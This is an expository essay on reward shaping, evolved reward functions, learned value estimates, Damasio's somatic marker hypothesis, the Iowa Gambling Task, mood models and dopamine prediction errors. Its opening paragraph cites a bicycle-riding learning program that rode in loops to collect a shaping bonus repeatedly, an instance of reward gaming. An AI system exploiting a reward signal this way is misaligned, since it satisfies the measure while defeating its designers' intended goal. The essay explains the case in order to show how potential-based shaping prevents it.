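Engineers often guide a learner towards its goal by adding a bonus to the reward, which is called shaping. Shaping can easily go wrong. One program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for every move from s to s′ pay the bonus

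F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For any choice of Φ, under standard conditions, a policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. This is because the bonuses cancel along a path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last one vanishes because of discounting, or because the end of the task has a potential of 0. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the agent starts. The agent's choices can't affect that, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

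Suppose a goal with a reward of 1 lies three steps along a corridor, and γ is 0.9. The best achievable values are 0.81 at three steps from the goal, 0.9 at two and 1 at one. With these values as potentials, the first step forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and stepping back earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The learner finds out about the mistake immediately, before it reaches the goal. When the potentials are the values under the best policy, the immediate reward plus the bonus is the TD error, and the best action in any state is the one for which this sum is highest on average.

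If this is replaced with a cruder bonus of 0.5 for every step forward and no penalty for going back, walking to the goal is worth about 2.17, while going back and forth forever between the first two positions is worth about 2.63. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a proof that the potential form is also necessary. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling it can make a bad policy look best.

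Under the theorem, evolution could build in a rough sense of which situations are promising, and even a wrong sense would not change which behaviour is best. But a learner may take very long to find that behaviour. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives the bonus with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its action values. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections to their action values. They also behave identically if they choose by comparing the action values within a state, since Φ(s) raises all of these equally. For such learners, a shaping bonus is therefore equivalent to an inborn starting guess.

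The equivalence also shows how a potential can do harm. If the starting estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the learner tries something new whenever a result falls short of its estimate. Inborn estimates that are too low could therefore, in principle, do no harm in the long run but slow learning enough to do serious harm within a lifetime.

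A potential also cannot give a learner a new goal or a lasting taste. Singh and colleagues point out that experience eventually washes out the starting estimates, while curiosity and other inborn motives last as long as hunger does. If emotions were only shaping signals, they would matter less as a person gained experience. That may be true of some fears, but it describes affection and curiosity poorly.

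### Simulated evolution of rewards

Reproductive success comes very late as feedback on behaviour, even compared with the result of a chess game. The review *Learning and evolution* contrasts the number of offspring, the single number that selection acts on, with the huge amount of information an animal's senses deliver throughout its life. This information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing, but evolution may be able to turn it into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning must include an inborn evaluation of this kind to make behaviour more adaptive. Their example is pain, since many things that damage an animal hurt. They also argue that the evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviour it applies to.

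Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had tried this in a simulated world. Each creature inherited a neural network that turned what it sensed into a score and stayed fixed for life. A second network chose its actions and changed as the creature lived, becoming more likely to repeat an action if the score rose afterward. The creatures got no outside feedback about what was good for them, so useful evaluation networks could spread only through survival and reproduction. Evolution and learning together produced lasting populations more successfully than either did alone.

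Singh and colleagues asked whether fitness itself would be the best reward for a learner. Their first world had 36 squares and two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always contained food, but after the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the next step. Fitness was the amount of food eaten in a lifetime. The agent learned action values by trial and error, and the researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which gave different scores to being hungry or full while the boxes were open, half-open or closed.

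In one version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did could raise its fitness during that time. The best reward function still scored opening a box slightly higher than ordinary hunger, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. As a result, the agent played with the boxes before there was any food, and when the food arrived it already knew how to reach and open both. It then ran back and forth between them, while an agent with the best reward based on fitness alone mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The rewards had to be balanced carefully, because with some reward functions the agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

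The second world had three short corridors with a worm at the end of one, and the agent could see the worm only from the worm's own square. After the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. This agent learned a model of the world and planned with it, but the model had no memory of where the agent had just been, so it kept predicting worms where the agent had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating found about one worm on average, and one that moved at random found about 61. With the best reward function, the agent found about 409. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the agent hadn't recently taken in the same situation.

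A learner with unlimited time and an accurate model would not need such a reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that inborn rewards make up for the learner's limitations, which shaping can't do when the correction has to last. They also find that the best rewards in the box world reflected what was true in every layout, that the agent has to open a box to eat, while the agent's learned values reflected where the boxes were in its own layout.

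These results support the idea that evolution would equip a learner with simple signals that speed up its learning. But the signals are rewards, and each agent still has to learn its own value function. The researchers also chose by hand which features a reward could depend on, and tested each reward in the same kind of world they had selected it for. Neither experiment tests Sutskever's claim that emotions remain useful in a world very unlike the one they evolved in.

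### Learning rules found by automated search

Evolution may also have shaped how people learn from rewards, whatever the rewards are. Several groups have had computers search for learning rules, partly to find out whether value functions emerge without being built in. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched over formulas for training an agent. Starting from scratch on simple control and grid tasks, the search rediscovered TD learning. However, the agents already chose actions using value estimates, so the search only had to find a way to learn values, without first discovering that an agent could use them.

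The stronger evidence comes from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). Each agent in the study produced a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A separate network, the learning rule, computed how to change both from the rewards and the agent's outputs. The researchers trained this rule on many agents in small grid worlds and chains of choices, adjusting it so that agents that learned by it earned more reward. The rule updated each agent every 20 steps, but most attempts lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, so the 30 numbers could be very useful if they came to predict the distant future.

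The 30 numbers did contain information about a state's value. A small network trained to read the true value from them did almost as well as ordinary TD learning. The numbers also contained the values for shorter time horizons, which TD's single estimate did not capture. The rule updated the predictions by a form of bootstrapping that nobody had programmed. In another version, the researchers supplied a standard value function and let the search find only the policy update, and this did much worse. Agents trained with the full rule beat human scores in 14 Atari games, although the search that found the rule had used nothing like those games. The rule still did worse than the best methods designed by people.

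This is good evidence that a search for fast learning tends to arrive at something like a value function. It fits the premise about simple signals less well, because the version with a single standard value did worse than the one with 30 numbers.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) scaled up the approach. The researchers trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and improved as the training games increased in number and variety.

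*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the action values that Disco103's agents maintain. The designers built in a value prediction and left only the additional predictions without a set meaning. These came to anticipate large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be. The 2025 result therefore shows that other predictions are worth adding to a value function, but it is not a second case of a search producing a value function.

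The search for the rule also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play, and that training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processors. In a small test by Gaspard, with simple networks and 4 million steps per agent, DQN (a value-based method from 2015) beat Disco103 on four of six games. The agents were much smaller than those the rule was developed for, so the result is weak evidence against the rule in general, but it does show that the rule's advantage depends on the setting.

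Luo tested robustness more directly, using a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Disco103 keeps a running memory of how an agent's learning has gone. Agents with this memory learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but agents without it failed when the rewards were smaller than normal. When Luo reversed the paddle's controls partway through, Disco103's agents seemed to recover faster than DQN's, but the lead disappeared once both methods stored the same amount of old experience. At least part of the apparent advantage therefore came from how quickly each method discarded outdated data, rather than from a more adaptable learning rule.

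A rule of this kind receives the game's rewards but not the picture on the screen, so it can't contain anything like a fear of heights, which makes it quite unlike an emotion. If people inherited something comparable, it would be an ability to learn from any reward.

### Steering signals and learned valence

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes an account of the brain that combines an inborn reward with a learned value. He distinguishes a Steering Subsystem from a Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and produces the signals behind pain, hunger and other drives. Genes largely specify how it works. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge of the world. Parts of it learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem will do.

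One of these predictions concerns what Byrnes calls valence, a single number for how good or bad the current thought is. Thoughts with positive valence tend to stay in mind and lead to action, while thoughts with negative valence give way to others. For example, a driver who considers overtaking on a bend drops the idea because it feels bad, without needing to experience a crash first. Valence is similar to a learned value function, and the steering signals that train it are more like rewards.

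Byrnes's account also suggests an answer to a problem that Sutskever left open. Sutskever can see how genes might connect dopamine neurons to a smell sensor, but not how they could make people care about their standing in society, which no sensor detects. He considered whether evolution marks a fixed location in the cortex, but rejected this because children who lose half their brain still have all the usual regions, now in the other half. Byrnes's account suggests that genes could build crude detectors for things like faces and tones of voice, and the Learning Subsystem would learn which of its concepts predict the resulting signals. The genes then wouldn't need to locate the concept of social standing. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes treats the details of social drives as unsolved.

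### Other explanations of fast human learning

A teenager starts driving lessons with much more than an inner evaluator. Sutskever himself is fairly sure that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, and he thinks evolution may have given people a great deal of help with vision and movement. A learner also knows how heavy objects move and what other drivers are likely to do. Someone with a good enough model of the world can predict that steering towards the kerb will make the car hit it, without having to try it.

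The review *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* proposes that people switch between several learning systems. In an unfamiliar environment, people rely on planning with a model, which is flexible but demanding, and on learning from a single event, which is fast but can blame the wrong cause. In other situations, they rely more on simple habits and slow, careful inference. On this view, people learn quickly because they use the fast systems when they know little, and an evaluator is only one part of how they learn.

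An agent that plans still needs an evaluator, because it has to rank the futures it considers. In the worm experiment, the agent planned with a model at every step, but it did far worse than chance when its only reward was for eating.

*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* attributes the difference to built-in assumptions. Deep networks start with weak ones, so they need implausible amounts of data. Training a network on a wide mixture of tasks can give it stronger assumptions about what a new task will be like. People may have acquired theirs through evolution and childhood. If so, a driving lesson would mostly fill in details of a task they nearly know.

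Much human learning also comes from other people. Patel described how researchers learn from a mentor who shows them code and explains how to think about a problem, without scoring each lesson. A learner driver who is told "You braked too late" knows which action went wrong, which a failed test alone wouldn't reveal. But language models train on far more explanations than any person could read, so access to instruction can explain why people need less data only if people also learn more from each explanation.

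Sutskever attributes the main difference to generalization. He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. When Patel asked what the second student had done before those 100 hours, Sutskever said only that such people have "it". He also argues that people learn mathematics and programming well even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and infers that people simply have better machine learning.

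An inborn evaluator is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Evolution may have given people curiosity and a dislike of failure, but it can't have given them an opinion about a particular line of code. A programmer has to learn to sense that a design is going wrong, and that sense is useful on a new project only if it carries over from old ones. Similarly, a driver may feel uneasy near the kerb because of what they learned from cycling. A value function that is good after ten hours of experience already generalizes well, so it can't fully explain good generalization.

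Someone who lost their emotions but kept their perception, knowledge and language would provide a way to test these explanations against each other. If the evaluator matters most, that person should learn and decide badly despite their intact abilities. Sutskever presents the brain-damaged man he describes as such a case.

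## What brain damage, gambling tasks and mood show about emotion as evaluation

Sutskever described to Patel, from memory, an unnamed man with brain damage he had read about. The published cases are less clear-cut than his account. He said a stroke or an accident had eliminated the man's emotional processing, so that he no longer felt sad, angry or animated. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and did fine on tests, but he needed hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions.

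### The accountant behind the story

Much of the description fits a patient whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio reported in 1985 under the initials EVR. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) summarises his case. EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. He was back at work three months after surgeons removed it. He soon left for a building business with a sacked former colleague, and lost all his savings. Later employers dismissed him because he was late and disorganised, and two marriages ended. Yet two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a memory score of 140, on scales where 100 is average.

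In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, and *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) treats Elliot and EVR as the same man. His good test results, flat emotions and ruinous investment match Sutskever's account, but he had a tumour and an operation rather than a stroke or an accident. "No emotion" is also too strong. Damasio found him calm and detached, even about his own misfortunes, but he occasionally got angry for a moment.

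The closest parallels to the socks example come from several sources. EVR compared brands, prices and ways of paying before he bought anything small, and on some days he did little but shave and wash his hair. At work, Elliot could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. Another of Damasio's patients spent most of half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment. Monbiot (1996), in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio*, describes patients who spend hours deciding which of two doors to go through. Sutskever may have merged some of these. His version also leaves out that Elliot often made big decisions too quickly, going into business and into marriage against the advice of everyone around him.

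Damasio's group looked hard for an intellectual defect that would explain all this and didn't find one. Elliot could think of ways out of an awkward social situation and predict how a scene between people would turn out. He considered the consequences of actions more often than the comparison group did. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a hidden sorting rule from the examiner's feedback and must notice when the rule changes, so he could still learn from feedback that was immediate and clear. Yet after listing plenty of workable options in one session, he remarked that he "still wouldn't know what to do."

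Elliot had learned how to run his life before the tumour, so his case is mostly about using an evaluator to choose, and only indirectly about using one to learn. Damage in infancy is more informative about learning. Loring and Meador describe two young adults with early frontal injuries, one from a road accident at 15 months and one from tumour surgery at 3 months. Both stole, and neither could keep a job. Unlike EVR, they also gave poor answers when merely asked about social situations, presumably because they had never learned the right ones. From the age of three, one did not respond normally to punishment. These cases are consistent with the idea that people need an evaluator to learn social rules, but with only two patients we can't separate that from the other effects of growing up with a damaged brain.

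Accounts of the same patient can also differ. Damasio's *Descartes' Error* and Loring and Meador's chapter both discuss a man who fractured his skull at 16. The surgeon Wilder Penfield later removed about a third of the man's frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Damasio lists him among patients who could not hold a job, but Loring and Meador report that the operation ended his violent moods and that he then served in the army, found work without difficulty and managed his own money.

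### Somatic markers

Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options, which left his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body), when a person considers an option, the brain normally recalls how similar choices turned out and reactivates part of the bodily state that went with the outcome, such as a tight stomach or a racing heart. An unpleasant state warns the person away from the option, and a pleasant one makes it more attractive. The person drops most of the unpromising options this way before thinking carefully about the rest.

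The signal does not have to involve the body each time. Damasio proposes that with experience the brain learns a shortcut, the "as-if" loop, in which the areas that sense the body behave as if the bodily state had occurred. A marker can also make someone hesitate without any feeling they could report.

In reinforcement learning terms, this is close to a learned value that prunes a search, as in AlphaGo. Damasio pointed to a model of foraging bees by Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski, who later linked dopamine to TD errors. In the model, nectar triggers a chemical signal that spreads widely through the bee's brain and makes the bee more likely to land on flowers of the same colour. Real bees seem to form such a preference after as few as three visits.

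However, a somatic marker is supposed to do more than a value function does. Dunn and colleagues explain that it also keeps an option in attention and working memory long enough to be useful. Losing somatic markers could therefore make a person distractible as well as indifferent. Damasio considered this possibility for Elliot, who would abandon a sorting job to spend all day reading one of the documents.

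The role of the body is the most disputed part of Damasio's theory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the theory as a weakened revival of William James and Carl Lange's nineteenth-century view that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's own body. The objection is that the brain has to evaluate an event before it can produce the right bodily response, so it hardly needs to sense that response to learn the evaluation. Dunn and colleagues also found little causal evidence that signals from the body improve decisions. A value function could work without such signals. But without the body, Damasio's theory is left with a stored prediction of good or bad outcomes, and it is no longer obvious why that prediction should count as an emotion.

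Damasio and the psychologist Daniel Tranel first tested the hypothesis by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and roughly measures arousal. Patients with frontal damage responded normally to a sudden noise. They did not respond at all to pictures of injuries and disasters, although they could describe what was horrible about them. One said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him, but they didn't. The patients had lost reactions that depend on knowing what a picture means, while keeping the inborn reaction to a loud noise.

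### A game with two losing decks

Antoine Bechara, a postdoctoral researcher in Damasio's laboratory, designed a task to detect in the lab the difficulties that the patients had in everyday life. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one card at a time. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know that in advance.

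| Deck | Win on each card | Typical penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Five, of 150 to 350 each | −250 |
| B | 100 | One, of 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | Five, of 25 to 75 each | +250 |
| D | 50 | One, of 250 | +250 |

*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) prints the original order of the cards. Each of the first eight cards in deck B pays 100. The ninth pays 100 but also loses 1,250, a net loss of 1,150.

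Suppose a player values each deck at the average of what it has paid so far. From the first card to the eighth, the estimate for deck B is 100, which is twice what a winning card from C or D pays. On the ninth card the prediction error is −1,150 − 100 = −1,250, and the new estimate is

(8 × 100 − 1,150) / 9 ≈ −39

If the player keeps drawing, four more wins bring the estimate back to about +4 after thirteen cards. The fourteenth card brings another penalty of 1,250, and the estimate drops to about −79. Over many cards it settles near the true average of −25 a card.

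A player who likes deck B at the start is therefore judging correctly from the evidence. After B's first penalty, the same reasoning ranks it well below D, which still averages 25 a card after its own first penalty, so players do better if they then give up their early preference for B.

Dunn and colleagues report that in the first study by Bechara's group, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets) kept preferring A and B. Elliot, one of the patients who failed, described himself as cautious and could say at the end which decks were bad, but he played the same way when he returned some months later.

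The patients also did badly in a later version of the task, in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger occasional wins, so greed for larger wins alone doesn't explain their choices. Bechara's group described them as having "myopia for the future".

A study of seven patients and twelve healthy people also measured skin conductance. Both groups showed a response after they won or lost. Over time, the healthy players began to respond in the seconds before they chose a card, and more strongly before choosing from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

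A missing prediction explains this pattern better than a missing reward does. The outcome still registered with the patients, but they had no advance signal of it when they chose. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) also describes patients with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that takes part in emotional reactions. These patients, by contrast, responded to neither wins nor losses, but they also played badly. A learner with no reward signal should fail too, because it has nothing from which to learn a prediction.

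Skin conductance is a crude measure of value, though, because it rises with excitement as well as dread. The bad decks have both larger wins and larger losses, so a stronger response before choosing from them could reflect how much is at stake rather than how badly they pay on average. Dunn and colleagues list this kind of ambiguity among their main objections.

### What players know, and when

Damasio's group argued that the body's response accompanies good play and also comes before the player understands the game. In a 1997 study, they stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards and asked what they thought was going on. According to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005), healthy players typically had a hunch about the decks by the fiftieth card and a clear idea by the eightieth. Before they had the hunch, they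 had already begun to sweat ahead of risky choices and to prefer the good decks.

Players' choices also didn't always match their understanding of the game. About three in ten of the healthy players never worked out the game but played well anyway. Three of the six patients did work it out but kept choosing the bad decks. The patients' result is more striking, but the sample is very small.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague. They repeated the experiment with healthy players only, and without measuring skin conductance. The original questions produced the same result as before. They then asked more specific questions. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, players had to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate the deck's average result and the number of losses to expect in ten cards. Most players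 knew a good deal about the decks, and much earlier than the 1997 study had suggested. Their reports were more reliable than their choices, since players who could name the better decks did not always pick from them.

In their reply, Bechara and colleagues accepted the result but denied that it mattered much. They wrote that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is conscious of the facts. They also argued that the finding supported their view, because if knowledge alone does not settle a choice, some people will know the best strategy and not follow it. And if anticipatory sweating were only a result of conscious knowledge, the patients who understood the game should have sweated too. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* defends the hypothesis similarly and notes that critics often assume the markers must be unconscious or must replace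 reasoning.

The reply makes a good point about the patients but is less convincing on healthy people, where the original claim was about whether bodily responses or knowledge came first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested this by questioning players every ten cards while recording their skin conductance. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their anticipatory responses did not distinguish good decks from bad.

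Before players showed any knowledge of the decks, their bodily response to a penalty was larger for the bad decks, but only among players who showed knowledge later. That could mean a stronger reaction to a loss helps people learn, or that people who pay more attention both react more and learn more. Either way, it is a response to an outcome, which is closer to a reward or an error than to a prediction. The evidence that a bodily prediction guides healthy players before they know anything about the decks now looks weak.

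Dunn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the task as a whole. They argued that players can work out the payoffs more easily than its designers thought, and that simpler theories explain the results about as well as Damasio's. But they found reasonable support for the involvement of the brain areas he had proposed. A later study of 344 patients with brain damage, described in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), linked poor play most strongly to damage in the ventromedial region.

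### Failing to give up a preference

Maia and McClelland offered another explanation of the patients' choices. Deck B looks best for eight cards and then turns out to be bad, so a person who has trouble reversing a preference will fail the task even with normal emotions. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had found in 2003 that patients with ventromedial damage have this trouble in a much simpler task. In 2005 Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral region, the upper side part of the frontal lobes, still played badly, which suggests that they had failed the original task for a different reason, such as poor working memory.

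Bechara and colleagues answered that reversing a preference itself requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. That makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because almost any failure to change course could then count as a missing marker. They added that many of their patients do very well on the Wisconsin test, which also requires them to abandon a rule that has worked. This argument is somewhat persuasive, and Elliot is an example of such a patient.

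They also reported that patients leave a bad deck after a large loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. In a mathematical model of the patients' choices, the latest outcome mattered more than the whole history. A learner that remembered only the last card from deck B would value the deck at 100 after each of the first eight cards, at −1,150 after the ninth, and at 100 again after the next win, so one more try would restore its old preference. On this reading, the patients' value estimates reflect too little of their past experience.

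Healthy players don't choose as if they were carefully averaging each deck's results either. When Chiu and Lin gave 48 students a modified version with larger wins and losses, the students preferred decks B and D, where losses are rare, even after 200 cards. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a survey in which healthy players chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies of the task. They discuss how a simple rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss, describes many people's choices quite well.

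A person with accurate value estimates might still choose deck B, because each extra unit of money may matter less as the sums get larger. If the felt size of a result grew with its square root, for example, deck B's nine wins of 100 and one net loss of 1,150 would average about +5.6 a card. Deck D would average about +4.9, deck C about +3.5 and deck A about −0.9. A perfect learner with that inner reward would slightly prefer deck B and would lose money even though its predictions were correct.

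Other experiments do suggest that ventromedial damage disturbs values. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients whose simplest preferences are less consistent than other people's. A patient who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may still choose Z over X. In another study, patients kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of. They also had trouble learning which of two decks won more often, even before the odds changed, which is harder to explain as a failure to reverse earlier learning. None of these tasks depends on the order of cards in the Iowa game.

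The link to emotion is weaker. Schneider and Koenigs also report a study in which such patients had normal emotional responses when experimenters tried to change their mood, and generally had more negative feelings than other people. The evidence on regret is mixed, possibly because the damage extended further to the side in some studies. Bechara and Damasio have suggested that the region matters for emotions about what may happen but not for reactions to what has happened, which would fit both the skin conductance results and a value function.

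The patients give fair support to the idea that the brain has a learned evaluator whose loss makes people choose badly despite intact knowledge, but much less to the idea that this evaluator is emotion. An injury that impairs both feeling and choice doesn't show that the loss of feeling causes the bad choices, and some patients seem to choose badly while feeling a great deal. Emotional reactions can also get in the way. Damasio tells of a patient who drove to the laboratory over icy roads, saw other drivers mishandle skids and leave the road, and calmly explained the correct way to handle one. A lack of fear may help a driver who already knows what to do. The story doesn't show whether a beginner could have learned to drive without fear.

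### Happiness, mood and the size of a surprise

Researchers who have measured feelings moment by moment, and compared them with the quantities in a learning model, tend to connect them with errors more than with values. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Every few choices, the participants rated how happy they were. The researchers could predict the ratings with this equation, in which each sum runs over all the choices so far:

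happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. If the person gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payout, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual payout minus that average. The number φ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of older choices fades. The weights w determine how much each part matters, and w₀ is the person's usual level of happiness.

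Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. Its average payout is 5, so winning gives a prediction error of +5 and losing gives one of −5. Winning adds 5w₂ + 5w₃ to happiness, and losing adds 5w₂ − 5w₃. Because w₃, the weight on prediction errors, was larger than w₂, the weight on the average payout, losing lowers happiness even though the person has lost no money.

If all three weights were equal and nothing faded, the sums would add up to the person's total winnings. The researchers found that recent expectations and surprises explained how happy people were, but total winnings so far did not. They found the same result in 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones.

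Values and prediction errors are easiest to tell apart when nothing changes. A player who has settled on deck D and knows how it pays can expect 25 a card, so the deck's value stays positive while the prediction errors average zero. If happiness is a value, the player should stay pleased with the deck, but if it is a prediction error, the pleasure should fade as the winnings become expected. Rutledge's equation gives positive weight to both expectations and prediction errors, but prediction errors dominate.

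Eran Eldar and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, apply the same idea to longer periods. They propose that mood is a running estimate of whether rewards are getting better or worse in general. In its simplest form, mood m moves a small part of the way towards each new prediction error:

m ← m + η(δ − m)

The step size η (eta) sets how many recent events count. Several good surprises in a row raise the mood m, which then affects how good the next reward seems.

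This could make learning faster when many things change together. An animal that expects 10 pieces of fruit from each tree might find 14 on the first few it visits, because spring has come. If it keeps a separate estimate for each tree, it has to discover the improvement one tree at a time. With a step size of 0.1, a harvest of 14 raises a tree's estimate from 10 to 10.4. If a good mood makes 14 seem like 16, the estimate rises to 10.6, which is sensible while the trees are still improving. But when the improvement stops, the animal expects too much. Ordinary harvests then disappoint it, its mood falls, and the same mechanism makes it undervalue what it finds. Eldar and colleagues suggest that an exaggerated version of this cycle may contribute to mood disorders.

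Of these theories, this one comes closest to Sutskever's remark that emotions modulate the human value function. Mood here is an average of the value function's errors, not the value function itself, and it changes how the function learns. It is also about as simple as Sutskever thinks emotions are, because it is a single number that applies to every kind of reward. But a mood that reflects the whole week would be a poor guide to how well a learner driver is driving at this moment.

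Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden University, has a theory of briefer emotions, which he proposes are manifestations of TD errors. In his theory, joy is a positive error, when things have just become better than the agent expected, and distress is a negative one. Hope and fear come from anticipating such errors. The TD error of −0.4 from the dropped minus sign in the maths problem would count as distress. A driver drifting towards the kerb would feel distress as the prospects worsen, and fear when imagining the bump.

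Of these feelings, fear and hope are the closest to a value, because they concern something that has not happened yet. But on Broekens's theory they respond to an expected change, so a person whose prospects are steadily bad would not necessarily be afraid. This is still compatible with an inner value function. An agent needs a value estimate to compute a TD error, so if feelings follow these errors, that is indirect evidence that people have such a function. The feeling would then be an output of the evaluator, whereas Sutskever's "value function thing" suggests that it is the evaluator itself.

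Engineers have begun to use the idea to show people what a learning robot is doing. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, started from 816 statements by people who had watched a simulated cleaning robot learn. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour, or decided that a robot which kept failing was learning nothing. The researchers therefore designed a signal, Insight, that rises whenever the robot's value estimates are changing a lot:

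Insightₜ = (1/N) Σ |δₜ₋ᵢ|

This is the average size of the last N TD errors, ignoring their sign, with N set to 5 in the tests. The robot moved around a grid of 64 squares. It earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt it cleaned and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase.

Early in training, the signal peaked when the robot reached a reward. Later the peak moved towards the start of each attempt, and the signal shrank as the robot's behaviour settled. Hilpert and colleagues tested it only in simulation, so we don't know whether people teach better when they can see it. By design, the signal also doesn't show whether the robot is doing well, which a value function would. If the robot expects nothing, reaching the exit gives an error of +1 and breaking a vase gives an error of −1. After four uneventful steps, both give an Insight of 0.2, which shows the teacher only that the robot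 has learned something.

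## Dopamine as a prediction error signal

If feelings follow prediction errors, the brain must compute those errors somewhere. The leading candidate is a small group of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons fire and how the connections between them change. Most of these dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area and the neighbouring substantia nigra. They send fibres to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Many dopamine experiments focus on the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

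### Juice, a light and a missing reward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used TD learning to explain recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons.

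A small example shows why this looks like a TD error. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the learner has a step size of 0.5. The trial has two states, "light on" and "waiting". The monkey can't tell when the next light will come, so the time before it has a value of about 0. The TD errors are then:

| Trial | Light comes on | Waiting begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
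| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Third | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| After learning | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +1 | 0 | −1 |

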